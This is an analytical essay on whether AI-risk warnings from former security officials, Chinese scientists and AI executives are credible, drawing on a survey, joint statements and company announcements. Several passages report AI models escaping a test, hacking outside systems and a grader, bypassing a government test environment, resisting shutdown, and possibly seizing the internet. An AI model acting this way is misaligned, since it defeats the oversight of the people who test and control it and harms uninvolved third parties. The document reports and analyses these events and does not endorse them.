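Retired officers and officials now warn about AI as well as climate change. Some think people could lose control of AI systems. Others worry about weapons that choose their own targets, cyberattacks, or China getting ahead. Probably only the warning about losing control is unexpected from someone who spent a career in defence or intelligence. Most people expect a general to say that America must stay ahead of China, and a general who says this often wants AI built faster.

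### Kissinger's two warnings

Henry Kissinger was 95 when The Atlantic published his essay on AI, *How the Enlightenment Ends*, in June 2018. According to RealClearWorld's *Kissinger Foresaw the Power and Potential of AI* (2024), many people were surprised he had a view on AI. Kissinger wrote in the essay that he had nearly skipped a conference session on AI three years earlier. He stayed to hear about a program that had learned the board game Go by playing against itself, and began to wonder whether humanity might share the fate of the Incas when the Spanish arrived.

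Kissinger had three main concerns. AI might misunderstand its instructions because it lacked context, and small deviations might grow into catastrophic ones. It might change how people think and what they value. And it might reach conclusions it could not explain. The first concern is close to safety researchers' concerns about control, and he thought it more likely than the science fiction scenario in which machines turn on their creators. He proposed a presidential commission of eminent thinkers.

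Kissinger also admitted that he lacked technical competence, and said he had organised informal discussions with people who knew more. This means he fails Lupia and McCubbins's test that a speaker should know something the listener doesn't. A reader could reasonably take the essay as evidence that AI experts had worried a very experienced statesman, but not as independent evidence that the experts were right.

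Kissinger was more specific in October 2023, a few weeks before he died, in *The Path to AI Arms Control*. He wrote it with Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist who has written about nuclear crises for decades. They argued that unconstrained AI was so likely to have catastrophic consequences that governments had to act at once. They wanted Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to discuss the danger in private, and companies to test new models for extreme risks before releasing them. Eventually, they wanted an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities.

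They rejected a pause, however, arguing that no great power had ever given up a technology that it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival. They also thought AI would be harder to control by treaty than nuclear weapons, because private companies develop it, inspectors cannot count it as they count missiles, and it advances too fast for long negotiations. So the best-known security veteran to warn about AI opposed what Mullen and Rice would ask for two years later, or something very like it.

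### Mullen, Rice and two people who gave reasons

Admiral Mike Mullen and Susan Rice signed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. Hardin quoted many of the signatories in the launch announcement, but not these two. People with very different fears could sign the statement, so it is unclear from their signatures which danger they had in mind. The press did not find Mullen an especially odd signatory. Fortune (2025) named Bannon and Beck as the surprises and mentioned Mullen afterwards, noting that he had served under presidents of both parties.

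Two less famous signatories with security backgrounds did explain why they signed. Jon Wolfsthal, a former senior director at the National Security Council, said developers must not release a technology as capable and lethal as humanity until they know it cannot escape human control. Mark Beall, a former director of AI policy at the Pentagon, said that when researchers warn of extinction and technology leaders build bunkers, it is prudent to listen.

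Beall had already made a longer case to Congress in June 2025, when he told the House committee on competition with China that the United States was in two races (Beall, 2025). The first was an ordinary contest with China for commercial and military advantage, which he said America should win through "deregulation and acceleration". He described the second, the race to superintelligence, as humanity against its own creation, and said it could only be survived. He suggested that a treaty might be possible if each side could verify what the other was doing. In a talk called *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, he warned that confusing the two races would invite catastrophe.

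Beall's testimony is a clever way to address a hawkish committee, because members can accept its surprising half without giving up the familiar half. Its serious weakness is that both races involve the same companies, chips and researchers, so it is hard to see how a country could accelerate in one and hold back in the other. A listener who wanted to go faster could take the testimony as permission.

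*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) treats loss of control as a problem of "indications and warning", the intelligence analyst's term for spotting signs of an attack before it comes. The paper was written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a Washington-connected think tank. Its framing meets the condition that a surprising message should still be something the speaker would plausibly say, because people expect intelligence analysts to look for early warnings, even if few expect them to worry about superintelligence.

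### Weapons, hackers and China

Autonomous weapons are a more natural subject for former officials. In June 2026, Beall and Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, signed a letter asking Congress to ensure that humans make the final decision to use lethal force. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group Carson now runs, publicised the letter. Earlier that year, Anthropic's contract negotiations with the Pentagon broke down over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon listed the company as a supply chain risk. More than two dozen people, including former defence and intelligence officials, protested to Congress, according to Gizmodo's *Former Military Officials, Academics, and Tech Policy Leaders Denounce Pentagon’s Tactics*.

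These signatories criticised the Pentagon, which is somewhat unexpected. But someone can want a human to approve every missile strike and still think superintelligence is a fantasy. Their letters are evidence about how the armed forces should use AI, but hardly any about whether people could lose control of it.

Warnings about cyberattacks are also predictable, though in the summer of 2026 they became harder to separate from warnings about losing control of AI. OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into an outside company's systems, apparently to find the test's answers. *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026), published in The National Interest and also posted by the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies, complained that barely anyone had treated this as a scandal and argued for stronger federal oversight. A security specialist who discusses such an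 incident can raise the question of control without leaving their field.

Former security officials' most familiar warning is about China. Dees (2026), in *A retired general's warning*, argued that America can't fight an AI arms race with technology it doesn't control. Condoleezza Rice, George W. Bush's secretary of state, told finance executives in 2026 about the risks that China's technological advances pose to the West, as Funds Society reported. Both may well be right, but a listener could have predicted what they would say, so their backgrounds add little to the evidence for it.

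Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, is harder to classify because he calls for something unusual, cooperation with a rival, but mostly for conventional reasons. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) argued that neither country can safely race ahead without talking to the other about the dangers. In another article that month, he emphasised military escalation, terrorist misuse and economic shocks. He did discuss a world in which superintelligence is close and AI systems improve themselves on PBS, but he was answering a question about what to do if China got there first.

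### What 111 practitioners think in private

Individual speakers may not be typical of their profession. The best evidence about their colleagues comes from a survey that the Institute for Security and Technology ran between April and July 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 111 people, 87% of whom had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. The respondents included retired generals and former under secretaries.

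The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75%, and 87% of respondents put the probability at 10% or more. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the press release for the survey, misreported this result by saying that 33% of respondents expected it to happen.

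The figure is also more alarming than the other answers. Only 26% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people by 2050, and most put the risk of extinction below 1%. Many apparently imagine a loss of control far short of disaster. When they ranked the main threats to national security, 72% put deliberate misuse by adversaries in their top three, compared with 39% for humans gradually ceding agency to AI. They also disagreed about what to do, with about 32% leaning towards safety, 29% towards speed, and most of the rest wanting a balance.

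Tkeshelashvili and colleagues emphasized their finding that 61% of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. But only 56 people answered both questions with a figure, so the 61% represents 34 people. Nine of those 34 chose the same range for both answers, and may have thought the risk was just below their limit.

Unlike with a list of signatures, readers of the survey know how many people the institute approached. It sent 350 invitations, and even if everyone who didn't respond would have put the chance of losing control below 10%, roughly a quarter of those invited would still have put it at 10% or higher. That is much more informative than knowing that one admiral is worried. However, the institute probably didn't invite people who think AI is unimportant, because it recruited through its own professional networks and asked participants to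 suggest others. Of the respondents, 93% had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy in some way.

Respondents also answered anonymously, so their answers could not harm their careers or win them publicity. Support was clearest in the cybersecurity section, where 93% favoured some mandatory standard, though only 42 people completed it. The institute noted that respondents' private support for mandatory rules "has not translated into broad public calls for the same". There may therefore be many more potential messengers than actual ones. Some may stay silent because they fear for their contracts or reputations, and others because they do not feel strongly enough to speak.

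Jack Shanahan is a retired Air Force lieutenant general who ran the Pentagon's first AI centre. In the foreword he wrote with the institute's chief executive, he pointed out that security experts disagree about whether anyone would notice a loss of control in time. He told AI companies that they were therefore working under more uncertainty than they had publicly admitted. Shanahan is a stronger messenger than Kissinger in one respect, because he has seen military AI fail. He wrote that the algorithms break down where the data is dirtiest and the stakes are highest.

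### Who they work for now

Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. Anthropic set up an advisory council of former security officials the following year. Katrina Mulligan, a former Pentagon official, leads OpenAI's government work. In Route Fifty's *Declining public trust in AI is a national-security problem*, she worried that too much caution would hold back American AI, and guessed that OpenAI was at most a couple of months ahead of China.

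The argument for such jobs is that they give former officials knowledge they could not get elsewhere. Companies keep much of their work secret, and the survey's respondents complained that the government has no independent way to test what it buys. A general on an AI company's board can ask to see test results. If he then said he was frightened, he would deserve more attention than a retired colleague who had relied on news reports.

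But the job also lets listeners attribute whatever he says to the company's interests. They could suspect that he wants faster development because of the company's contracts, or strict rules because they would burden its competitors. Several respondents already feared that dependence on industry expertise lets companies shape policy, which Cybersecurity Dive described as a concern about regulatory capture. A company post probably makes a former official better informed but less convincing, except when he criticises his employer.

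Money from the other side raises similar doubts. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the October statement, paid for the survey. It also partnered with the Federation of American Scientists on the federation's *Converging Risks* (2026), a project that Wolfsthal helped lead. Beall and Carson now run groups that campaign on AI policy. None of this shows that anyone was insincere, and Wolfsthal and Beall may have taken such work because they were already worried. But a former official whose job is to warn about AI is becoming a less unexpected messenger.

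### Congress as the audience

Kissinger and Allison wrote in Foreign Affairs, Beall testified to a committee, and the others mostly wrote letters to Congress or articles for policy and business readers, so most of them were not addressing voters. Officials and legislators are a sensible audience for them, because they are more likely than voters to know who someone like Carson is and to care what he thinks.

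Some specialists took up Kissinger's idea. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* mentioned it while proposing that a group of countries that restricts exports for chemical and biological weapons should also cover AI models. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nobody has shown that Kissinger and Allison brought about the agreement, and the two governments had their own reasons for it.

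A June 2026 amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) would require plans for a crisis involving highly advanced AI and for limiting the spread of such systems. Beall had recommended similar preparation a year earlier, but no evidence connects the amendment to his testimony. There is also no sign that Mullen's or Susan Rice's signature influenced any bill.

In the autonomous weapons letter, the former officials relied on Vice President JD Vance's authority more than they added their own. Americans for Responsible Innovation quoted Vance, who had recently told the Air Force Academy that humans, not machines, must make life-and-death decisions. A Republican in Congress who agreed with the letter could have been following Vance rather than the officials.

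Legislators seem to have responded more visibly to events than to messengers. Senators and representatives introduced three bills on military AI within a few months of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had escaped. Within two weeks, members of a House subcommittee had requested a briefing and Republican state attorneys general had told the company to preserve its records. Former officials may have helped politicians understand these incidents, but that would be difficult to trace.

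Legislators sometimes consider who is speaking. In a 2023 interview with The Cipher Brief, Representative Seth Moulton, a former Marine officer, said he took the industry's warning about extinction seriously because it came from people who stood to profit from AI. Most retired officers can't speak against their own interest in this way.

### A military that is buying the technology

The officers who warned about climate change described the military as mainly a victim of it, whereas the Pentagon is an eager customer for AI. OpenAI announced a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in 2025, and that June the Army said it would commission executives from OpenAI, Meta and Palantir as lieutenant colonels in the reserve. DiMolfetta (2026) noted in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans* that nearly half of the survey's respondents with government experience had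 worked for the Defense Department. The site that published the article also counted almost 1.7 million users of the Pentagon's AI platform.

Official policy also favors speed. The Pentagon wrote in its January 2026 AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Transformer reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had dismissed existential risk from AI. A retired officer who asks for a halt therefore contradicts his old institution much more directly than the climate generals did. That should make his position more surprising and, if he knows the subject, more informative. It also makes it easier for former colleagues to treat him as out of touch.

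The military buys AI, so it has first-hand experience of what can go wrong. In the spring of 2026, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship. This was the near miss Biddle accused the tech world of ignoring. He also complains that few people are asking the Defense Department whether its own use of AI could end in disaster.

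Officers are well placed to explain how a mistaken attack could happen, since they know how a false report moves up a chain of command. Their experience is much less relevant to whether a superintelligence would resist being switched off. The climate experiments suggested that trust in the military helps most when officers talk about security, and even there the evidence was thin. People may believe Admiral Mullen about a mistaken attack on a Chinese ship but doubt his expertise on superintelligence.

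## Chinese scientists in the Western AI debate, 2023 to 2026

Former security officials often cite China as the reason to build AI quickly. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes a version of this argument that he often hears in conversations about AI safety. It holds that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but can't unless China does too, and China won't.

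When told that China would not slow down, campaigners for slowing AI development reply that Chinese scientists are worried too. A Chinese scientist who warns of catastrophe is an unexpected messenger to Americans who assume that everybody in China just wants to win. Campaigners cite an admiral's warning as evidence about AI, but they cite a Chinese scientist's warning as evidence about China as well. This reply works only if the scientist means what he says and the Chinese government or Chinese companies act on his advice. They would not have to slow down alone, because the objection would also fail if China were willing to slow down together with the United States under an agreement that each side could check.

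### Who they are and what they signed

Four names come up repeatedly in the debate. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award (Jin, 2025, *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). Ya-Qin Zhang was president of the search company Baidu before he founded an AI institute at Tsinghua. Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua, chairs the Chinese government's expert committee on AI governance, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences is a member.

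Zeng told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that AI could cause human extinction. He had already signed that year's extinction statement and the earlier letter asking for a pause, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

In October 2023 Yao and Zhang founded the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Chinese and Western scientists meet there and agree on joint statements. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories of the first four. Zhang's institute, Tsinghua AIR, published the fifth in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026).

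| Meeting | What the signatories asked for | Which of the four signed |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Measures against worst-case outcomes, limits on reckless competition, and an international process for coordination | Yao, Zhang, Zeng |
| Beijing, March 2024 | A ban on AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its makers, help build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks | Yao, Zhang, Xue, Zeng |
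| Venice, September 2024 | International emergency agreements, proof from developers that their systems will not cross red lines, and research on verifying such claims | Yao, Xue, Zeng |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Compulsory safety testing and monitoring, red lines that an international body could help verify, and AI designed to be safe from the start | Yao, Zhang, Xue |
| London, April 2026 | Joint work against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological attacks, including legally binding tests and delayed release for dangerous models | Yao and Zhang, at least |

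The Oxford signatories saw "a serious risk that future AI systems may escape human control altogether", according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* reports that in Venice they suggested countries could make market access depend on compliance. None of the five groups asked for a general halt.

The London statement is mostly about terrorists and criminals, and mentions loss of control only near the end, as a future danger. Both governments have obvious reasons to keep AI-designed pathogens away from terrorists, so agreement on that is weaker evidence than the Beijing red lines about whether China would hold back its own most advanced systems.

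The same scientists also write with Western colleagues. In a 2024 article in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks, Yao, Zhang and Xue joined Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and others in urging companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. All three are on the steering committee of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which proposes research on topics such as measuring the risk of losing control of AI.

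### A panel on Capitol Hill

On 29 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a public discussion in the Capitol with the Western researchers Max Tegmark and David Krueger. Xue and Zeng joined by video. Sanders opened by quoting Yao's warning that "once large models become sufficiently intelligent, they will deceive people", according to the transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. Zeng said nobody yet had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe. Xue called the US–China race an "inaccurate narrative" and proposed "safe zones" where the two countries could work together despite their rivalry.

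Tegmark directly attacked the argument about China. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reported that he described a boy who killed himself after long exchanges with a chatbot, then said it made "absolutely no sense" to legalise such things "because China".

Others had used the scientists in a similar way. In June 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, described how some of China's leading AI thinkers had built a national safety body, and saw several possible ways for it to help address shared catastrophic risks. MIRI published its memo three weeks before Sanders's panel. The memo is a selection of evidence made by an advocate, as the phrase "promising signals" in its title suggests, and it omits the evidence that China is racing.

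The panel's critics were quick to mention where the two guests came from. Stoll's Daily Wire article, *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, called them "closely linked to the Chinese Communist Party". A Washington Post editorial called Sanders's idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard.

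Brendan Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI tries to interest conservatives in AI safety. Despite the scientists' support, he told Axios in *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) that the Chinese Communist Party was "obviously" America's adversary and that Washington should negotiate from strength. He probably knows his audience, since conservatives in focus groups on AI have also worried about China.

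Sanders is a divisive messenger, so it is hard to tell how much of the hostility was about the Chinese guests. Comments from politicians and journalists also do not measure public opinion. Measuring it would take a survey experiment in which Americans read the same warning, attributed to either Zeng or an American scientist, then say how dangerous they think AI is and whether they think China would keep to an agreement. The Chinese name might well make the warning more persuasive on one question and less persuasive on the other.

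### Whether the scientists mean it

The best evidence that these scientists are sincere is that they say much the same thing in China. Yao called for stronger safety governance in an interview with Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet. Zeng discussed the dangers of superintelligence with a commentator from the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) contains excerpts of that discussion in English.

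They have also asked for things that would be awkward for Chinese companies. The London signatories wanted developers to delay some releases, and thought this especially important for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify and nobody can recall. Chinese developers have been promoting such models.

Journalists can make the scientists sound more alike, and more alarmed, than they are. Broadband Breakfast reported that all four panellists thought Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of extinction was not overstated. In the transcript, Sanders put that question to the other three and asked Xue about international cooperation instead. Zeng agreed, but he also said he was not against powerful AI, and he hopes a breakthrough might one day produce a "super altruistic" superintelligence. He seemed at least as worried about people misunderstanding the AI they already have.

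These four are also unlikely to be typical of Chinese scientists, because in China, as elsewhere, the people who start and attend meetings on extreme AI risk are the ones who worry about it. Their signatures show that some eminent Chinese scientists are concerned, but provide very little evidence about what the rest think.

### How much influence they have

Chinese policy does not come entirely from Xi Jinping. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* cites the China specialist Matt Sheehan's view that a "world of ideas" inspires and shapes much of that policy. The four scientists are well placed in that world. Xue told Sanders that he and Zeng had worked on the committee that drew up China's AI governance principles. Yao, Xue and Zeng help lead the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Carnegie described.

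After both the Beijing and Shanghai dialogues, the scientists presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and company executives. IDAIS reports that officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm", though as an organiser it would be likely to report a favourable response. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) describes a meeting between Hinton and the city's Party secretary during the week of the Shanghai dialogue. The secretary talked about safety governance, but he also called AI a strategic priority for the city's development.

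Zheng Nanning, a less famous scientist, may be the better example. He briefed the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, on AI in April 2025. Three months later he warned publicly that self-improving AI could escape human control, according to *Special Edition*, a newsletter on that summer's World AI Conference in Shanghai.

The timing of official policy also suggests that the scientists may have influenced it. In March 2024 the Beijing signatories asked for red lines against AI that copies itself or seeks power. That September, a safety framework produced under the guidance of China's internet regulator said that future AI might do both and compete with humans for control (The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026). But these ideas could have come from elsewhere, since Western researchers had discussed them for years. The scientists have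 probably helped shape the language of Chinese policy, but there is no comparable sign that they have persuaded anyone to build AI more slowly.

### What Beijing has done

China's official warnings have become much stronger since 2024. The framework's 2025 version added a principle of "preventing loss of control". *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* reports that the government's emergency plan that year put AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics. In May 2026 regulators told developers of AI agents to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. In July Xi said that AI must always remain under human control. By September the framework's third version covered reports of AI systems resisting shutdown and breaking out of containment.

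Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, published the most striking text in November 2026. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet, but also that Qiushi did not call for slowing down. Three days after the Qiushi text appeared, Donald Trump met Xi, and the next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". China's short account of the meeting adds little detail.

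The claim that Beijing doesn't take these risks seriously is therefore out of date, but it is still fair to ask how high they rank. When Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six major AI risks in September 2026, he began with threats to "political security" (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Thorbecke (2026) noted in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* that Chen never mentioned extinction. China Media Project had already cautioned Western readers in *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) that Chinese and Western ideas of safe AI differ fundamentally. Chinese rules against unsafe AI may be partly meant to control what AI says about the Party.

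Enforcement is another weakness. *Local detours on a narrow path* cites a 2025 report that China's AI regulators work through campaigns that are "selective and uneven" and follow political orders. But this also means the Party could presumably restrain its AI companies quickly if it decided to.

### What Chinese companies have done

Chinese AI companies show no sign of slowing down. China has nearly 1,000 large language models, according to Bloomberg Intelligence (cited in Thorbecke, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, 2026). Alibaba publicly embraced the goal of superintelligence in 2025 (CSET, *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*, 2025). In August 2026, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed the restrictions of a British government test environment. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese AI was even advanced enough to run into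 the risks that worried Americans, and said that developers "may need to speed up their pace".

Zhipu AI is a good test of whether signing a statement affects what a company does. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed the Beijing statement, which called for a ban on AI that can improve itself autonomously. By November 2026, according to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". This would not necessarily violate the proposed ban, because people might stay in charge of the training, but it is an odd goal for a company whose chief executive supported the ban.

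Some of the people building these systems feel trapped. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote that if he slowed down, other companies would carry on and end his career anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, quotes him adding that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, which is the same argument that people in the US make about China.

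### Warnings as a way to slow a rival

Sceptics suspect that Beijing lets its scientists frighten Americans so that the United States will build less AI. If so, the scientists could give these warnings whether or not China intended to restrain itself, and the likelihood ratio would be close to 1. An American who believed what Zeng said about superintelligence would still learn almost nothing from it about China's intentions.

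China's behaviour in September 2026 doesn't fit this theory well. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the development of the most advanced AI worldwide, with China's cooperation. A government that wanted to scare Americans into stopping had good reason to welcome the proposal. Instead, the state newspaper Global Times called it a "Cold War" tactic, and Thorbecke reports that Beijing dismissed some of the American warnings as "fearmongering" meant to hold China back. Hawks in each country now suspect that the other country's warnings are a trick.

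That response also weakens the campaigners' case. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told The News International in *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. China might be more receptive to a pause it helped design, and the talk of joint guardrails is a small sign of that. But neither government has promised to slow AI development.

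The scientists' warnings would be stronger evidence of sincerity if they had visibly suffered for making them. State media print Zeng's views, and Xue's institute, Tsinghua I-AIIG, advertised his appearance with Sanders in *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026). Zeng was still on the national expert committee almost three years after he spoke of extinction at the UN. The scientists do take some risk by appearing with American politicians while the two countries are so hostile, and official tolerance could end. For now, though, general warnings about superintelligence seem to be safe in China.

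Criticising China's own AI policy is probably less safe. Liu cut short a remark about communism in his post because he feared the censors would block it. When Sanders asked what China was doing to regulate AI, Xue described a system with "weaknesses and problems here and there" that had supported the country's progress in a balanced way. He may believe that, but as chairman of a government committee he could hardly have said anything much harsher.

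## Technology executives who warn about AI, 2014 to 2026

Xue has to be careful about what he says because he advises the government. An American technology executive can say what he likes about AI, but his company sells it. When he warns of a catastrophe, some listeners think he is admitting that his product is dangerous, while others think he is promoting it.

In 2014 Elon Musk called AI probably humanity's biggest existential threat and compared developing it to summoning a demon. The next year he co-founded OpenAI with Sam Altman and others, hoping to build AI more safely than Google would. Altman, by then OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate in May 2023 that the technology could go "quite wrong" and proposed an agency to license the most powerful models. That July, Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, told senators that AI might soon help people carry out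 biological attacks.

Steve Wozniak signed both the 2023 letter asking for a pause and the 2025 call for a ban. He has had no part in running Apple for decades and has no AI model to sell, so he has little to gain or lose by warning people. The argument about self-interest applies mainly to the other three.

### Confession or advertisement

Representative Moulton took the industry's warning about extinction seriously because an executive who says his product could kill people gives customers a reason to leave and governments a reason to regulate him. Executives also see how unreleased models behave in tests, which a retired admiral doesn't. Amodei still runs his company, whereas the tobacco lobbyist Victor Crawford confessed only after leaving the industry.

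One objection is that these warnings serve as advertising. In *The Gentle Singularity*, a 2025 essay, Altman wrote that ChatGPT was in some sense "already more powerful than any human who has ever lived", and warned that even a small misalignment could do a lot of harm across hundreds of millions of users. An investor could take both statements as reasons to buy shares. But advertising can't easily explain warnings that came before the executives had AI companies of their own. Musk had none in 2014, and Amodei was working on AI's risks by 2016, about five years before Anthropic existed.

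Another objection is that executives want rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, the blogger saanyaojha calls this a familiar criticism of Amodei but rejects it, and sees him as someone who feels obliged to describe what is coming. The laws Amodei asks for are better evidence of his motives than a feeling of obligation that nobody can observe.

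Amodei set out his proposals on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators based inside the companies, all of which a large company can afford more easily than a start-up. But he also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits. A company trying to write itself easy rules would normally ask for the opposite. Mowshowitz (2026), who is often critical of Anthropic, strongly agreed with him on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei's proposed limit on using new models for AI research would apply only to the most capable models, so it would bind Anthropic before it bound a start-up.

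The charge that warnings excuse what the companies are doing anyway is harder to answer. Amodei says Anthropic sets an example of responsible development that other companies then have to match, and that this works best if Anthropic is in the lead. On that view, the more dangerous AI is, the more important it is for Anthropic to stay ahead. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* similarly uses human control to justify both developing AI further and limiting how powerful it gets. An executive could write the same essay whether he sincerely believed this argument or merely found it convenient.

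His company's behaviour is more informative. If he believes his warnings, the company is likely to sometimes accept a loss that its rivals don't share, and let outsiders verify it. If he is just advertising, he is likely to prefer promises that take effect only once everybody else has agreed.

### Three rivals call for a slowdown

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down automated AI research, and pointed out that competition discourages any company from slowing down alone.

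Amodei borrowed their phrase for *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The second was that the OpenAI models that had escaped from a test that summer had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of AI agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

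Amodei had previously been much less receptive to such demands. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he complained that some of the least sensible people worried about AI had called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He still thinks that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could have learned little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. His change of mind makes the warning more informative, especially because he says which events changed it. One of those events was a rival's accident, which was convenient for him, although he admitted that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

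Altman and Musk backed him the same day. Altman wrote that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks, and Musk wrote, "Dario is right" (Day, 2026, *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown*).

Competitors rarely agree on this, but these three gave up little by saying so. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If every company slows down equally, each keeps its competitive position and may spend less on training. Agreements between competitors to limit what they produce usually attract antitrust scrutiny, and Amodei acknowledged that some of the coordination he wanted would be legally difficult without the government's support. Musk's company, xAI, was behind Anthropic and OpenAI, so he might even have gained from a slowdown.

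Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, whatever its rivals did, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. This promise was riskier than others because evaluators with that much access could find something embarrassing. By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with outside evaluators.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In his November essay, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict large amounts of text. He wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

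The delay will probably make Anthropic start selling its next model later. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. She also notes that Anthropic had made its stock market debut less than two weeks earlier, so its new shareholders learned almost immediately that a product would be late.

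But the delay is less convincing as evidence of sincerity, because a company with no fear of catastrophe might also have delayed to stop thieves from copying its most valuable property. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and was moving its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover to race ahead, somebody inside would probably reveal it.

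Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Amodei also said Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment and related projects. That move is harder to explain as part of a normal cycle, though it also has a commercial benefit because customers prefer models that do what they're told.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a median estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though the forecasters think this is slightly too low. That is about one day for every two or three weeks of postponed pretraining. The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime.

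This figure of two to three days measures the delay's effect on the world, not how much Anthropic gave up. A company could prove its sincerity by wasting a lot of money without making anyone safer. So the figure doesn't show that Amodei is bluffing, but it does suggest that the sacrifice was smaller than "six weeks" sounds, because the company kept working during the delay.

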